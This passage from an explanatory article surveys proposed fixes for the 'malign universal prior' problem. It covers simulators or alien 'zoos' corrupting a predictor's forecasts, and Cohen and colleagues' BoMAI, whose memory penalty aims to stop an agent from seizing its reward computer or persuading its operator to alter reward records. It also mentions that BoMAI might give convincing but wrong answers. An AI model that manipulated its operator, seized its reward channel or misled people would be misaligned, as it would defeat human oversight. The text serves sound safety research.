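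A commenter on a 2025 post by Cole Wyeth makes the same point about a computable version of the prior, with limits on program length and running time. Another commenter replies that simulators can choose when to make their errors, and that a single error may be enough if the decision is irreversible. The simulators could also give false forecasts about actions that the agent then avoids, so no data would ever expose the forecasts as false.

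The bound may not apply if the forecasts affect the data, because the true source, like an environment that contains a second AIXI, may then be missing from the hypotheses.

In that post, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth shows why the threat should fade. A hypothesis in which simulators interfere at a particular moment must specify that moment. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so such moments become rarer as time passes, and the mixture eventually learns that it is not in a simulation of this kind. But description lengths grow very slowly, so the threat could last for many years.

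Wyeth had earlier rejected Christiano's argument altogether, reasoning that if the universal prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, then perhaps we should too, and the forecasts are not a mistake. Conversations at a conference changed Wyeth's mind. The universal prior does not assume that its data will come from something that makes predictions. They could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. When the data turn out to come from a robot's sensors, hypotheses about simulators gain an advantage, because simulators have a reason to imitate predictors. But we already know that anything that makes predictions is part of some world, so the prior gives too low a probability to something we should expect.

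This identifies a real defect, but Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. For the manipulation to work, the simulators' world has to be simple, produce life quickly and have vast computing power, and its inhabitants have to care about other universes and coordinate with rivals. The user's world must also be computable, yet contain someone able to work out what the simulators want. Wyeth's post is the newest of the ten in *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate that abramdemski last edited in February 2026.

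### The same problem without the universal prior

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an oracle that honestly forecasts the results of decisions. During a dispute with an alien civilization, its users ask whether their president will approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and if they give in. Ordinary evidence favours war. But the oracle reasons that such moments are rare in reality and take few resources to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation. Whoever runs the simulation may want to influence oracles like this one, and would show the president approving of whichever choice they prefer. The oracle estimates that simulators' values are more likely to resemble the aliens' than ours, so it forecasts that the president will approve of giving in.

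According to Matolcsi, the users' main mistake was asking for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose the oracle gives only a 0.1% probability to being in reality, but the decision affects a million times as much there as in a simulation. Weighted by importance, reality then counts about a thousand times as much as the simulations.

In an infinite universe, counting simulations no longer gives a definite answer, so they have to be weighted, and the universal prior is used to do this. A single simulation in a simple world can then outweigh reality, so the simulators don't need to run many. Matolcsi's remedy changes the question and leaves the prior alone, which preserves everything the prior can learn. But it works only if the difference in importance exceeds the odds in favour of the simulation. If those odds are 10^36 to 1, as in the earlier illustration, a factor of a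 million is far too small.

### Deleting the simulators by rule

The most direct edit would delete every program that contains manipulative beings. No procedure can identify all such programs, because that would require deciding what programs compute. The rule is also hard to state. Deleting every program that contains intelligent beings would remove the intended one, since our universe contains people. Deleting only programs whose beings affect the output would remove it too, because people build the camera and walk in front of it. The rule would have to target only beings who affect the output in order to influence whoever uses it, and until those beings act, their program's output matches the intended program's.

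Even a perfect rule for deleting simulators would not fully remove them, because some of the remaining hypotheses are themselves universal priors, which include the simulators with somewhat less weight. Deleting those universal priors too would mean the edited prior was no longer universal.

In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI agents, raises the possibility of an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses. It would use a theory of which civilizations are likely to run simulations, and Kosoy warns that building it might be very difficult. An agent with this prior could never conclude that we live in a simulation, even if we do.

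In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy argues that switching to another simplicity prior would not help, because the problem can arise for any agent that prefers simple hypotheses, states them in terms of its own observations, and can work out what simulators would want. Kosoy therefore thinks a reliable solution must change how hypotheses refer to the agent.

### Telling the prior about its user

The simulators lead because they use the fact that someone is making an important decision with the universal prior, and the intended program does not. The user knows this fact and can condition on it. In the earlier illustration, conditioning reduces the bits needed to specify the camera's position from 278 to 30, which puts the simulators 128 bits behind.

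Unlike deleting hypotheses by rule, conditioning the prior is based on evidence. It can also preserve dominance. If the conditioned prior is lower semicomputable, an equal mixture of it and the original prior is universal, and its log loss on any data is at most one bit higher than the original's. In this mixture, the intended program still leads by about 127 bits.

Kosoy suggests doing something similar by reweighting. The designer could define the prior so that hypotheses can refer to the agent's own source code with almost no added length. "The place where this code runs" would then be a short description of where the data come from. The designer could also supply a model of physics that hypotheses can refer to just as briefly. Both changes favour the intended program without removing any others.

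Taylor (2017), in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, argues that conditioning invites a different attack. In Taylor's example, people want to predict what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, and they give a predictor the data x leading up to the writing. Aliens who can guess x could build many such predictors, give each one x, and follow it with bits they choose, such as a manipulative message. If they build a thousand predictors for every genuine one, they choose what follows x in 99.9% of cases. A prior that takes its user's situation into account should therefore predict the aliens' bits.

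Ruling out simulations would not help either, because the aliens could use real planets, which Taylor calls "zoos", and use microscopic machines to influence what the person writes.

Taylor then considers giving more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe. A zoo has little influence, so genuine planets would count for more. But the designer would have to know in advance which parts of the universe matter, and aliens could exploit any mistake by giving their zoos control of a region the formula overvalues. Taylor is pessimistic about this approach and reports that Christiano was too. In a comment, Kosoy argues that an agent with the right goals wouldn't need this formula, because it would act as if it were on the planet where its choice mattered most. But an agent that learned its goals by watching a person would depend on forecasts of that person, which the aliens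 could also corrupt.

The difficulty is no longer a defect in the prior. If most predictors in the user's situation belong to aliens, the forecast is correct, and the remaining problem is how to act on it. If there are no such aliens, evidence about the universe can in principle count against the hypothesis that they exist.

Taylor doubts that the speed prior, which penalizes long computations, would be enough to exclude zoos and simulators. Simulating their worlds takes a long time, but a short, fast program could reason about the chance of being in a zoo without simulating the zoo's universe. A commenter asks how such a program could know what the aliens would output without simulating them, and Taylor's post does not settle this. The speed prior also lacks the dominance property of Solomonoff's prior.

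Xu describes a milder edit that makes the choice of universal machine depend on very precise historical data. Simulators who cannot reproduce that history cannot tell which version of the prior the user will have, so they cannot save 20 to 30 bits by targeting users whose version favours them. The edit preserves dominance because every possible choice is universal. It fails if some simulators can reproduce the history easily, or if different groups of simulators agree to cover all the versions between them.

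An agent could instead keep the original prior and act only when all the hypotheses above some minimum weight agree. Kosoy points out that if the minimum is very low, some hypotheses will always disagree and the agent will never act, while a higher minimum could exclude the intended program. With the simulators 120 bits ahead, the minimum would have to be around 10^(−36) to include it. This method is therefore more promising after conditioning has removed most of that lead.

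### Penalizing memory

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, edit the prior to control what an agent believes about the world outside its room. They worry that an agent like AIXI would learn that its reward depends on a certain computer, and then seize control of it. Their agent, BoMAI, runs in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode. By then the operator has already given that episode's rewards, so the agent should gain nothing by affecting the outside world.

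However, the agent has to believe this. Suppose under one world-model, the reward is the number the operator types during the episode. Under another, it is the number in a record that someone could alter after the door opens. If nobody has ever altered the record, both models fit all the data, but the second gives the agent a reason to persuade the operator to alter it. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if, roughly, its rewards do not depend on the outside world in this way.

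They give less prior weight to world-models that need more memory, because a model that tracks the outside world has more to store. A parameter β sets the strength of this penalty, and smaller values penalize memory more. Suppose each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's weight by β = 0.01. Needing 50 extra units then reduces a model's prior weight by a factor of 10^100, or about 332 bits. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, says that its proof requires a penalty on memory and contrasts this with earlier priors that penalize time.

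The agent plans with whichever world-model currently has the most weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that, from some point on, this model always uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. As with Ville's inequality, models that start with a tiny share of the weight have only a tiny chance of ever overtaking the accurate one.

The next step assumes that any non-benign model that predicts the agent's observations accurately enough uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model (the Space Requirements Assumption). If the penalty on memory use is severe enough, the agent then very probably settles on a benign model for good.

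There is little evidence for this assumption. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs with above-median scores on OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment. They present this only as a sign that the assumption is testable. Another problem is that the operator remembers the outside world, so an accurate model of what the operator will type may already have to store much of it. The penalty should also count against programs that simulate other universes, but a compact program that reasons about simulators might escape it, much as Taylor fears with the speed prior.

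BoMAI still learns to do its task. A human mentor sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode, with a probability that depends on how much the agent expects to learn. The agent has only a finite amount to learn, so this probability falls to zero. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof that it becomes benign also covers only the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer informal arguments for the period before that. They add that BoMAI might still give the operator convincing but wrong answers.

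For any fixed β above zero, the penalty only reweights the models. They are all proper probability measures, so their mixture is not universal in the strict sense, but it dominates every model in the class. If events outside the room did change the rewards, the agent could still learn this, though it might first need hundreds of bits of evidence. A smaller β makes a benign model more probable but also delays learning about anything in the room that takes a lot of memory to predict.

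The agent may never learn what its actions do after the door opens. Someone might be able to alter the record, but as long as nobody does, no observation favours a model that includes this possibility over one that leaves it out. The agent therefore keeps the model that needs less memory, even if the other is true.
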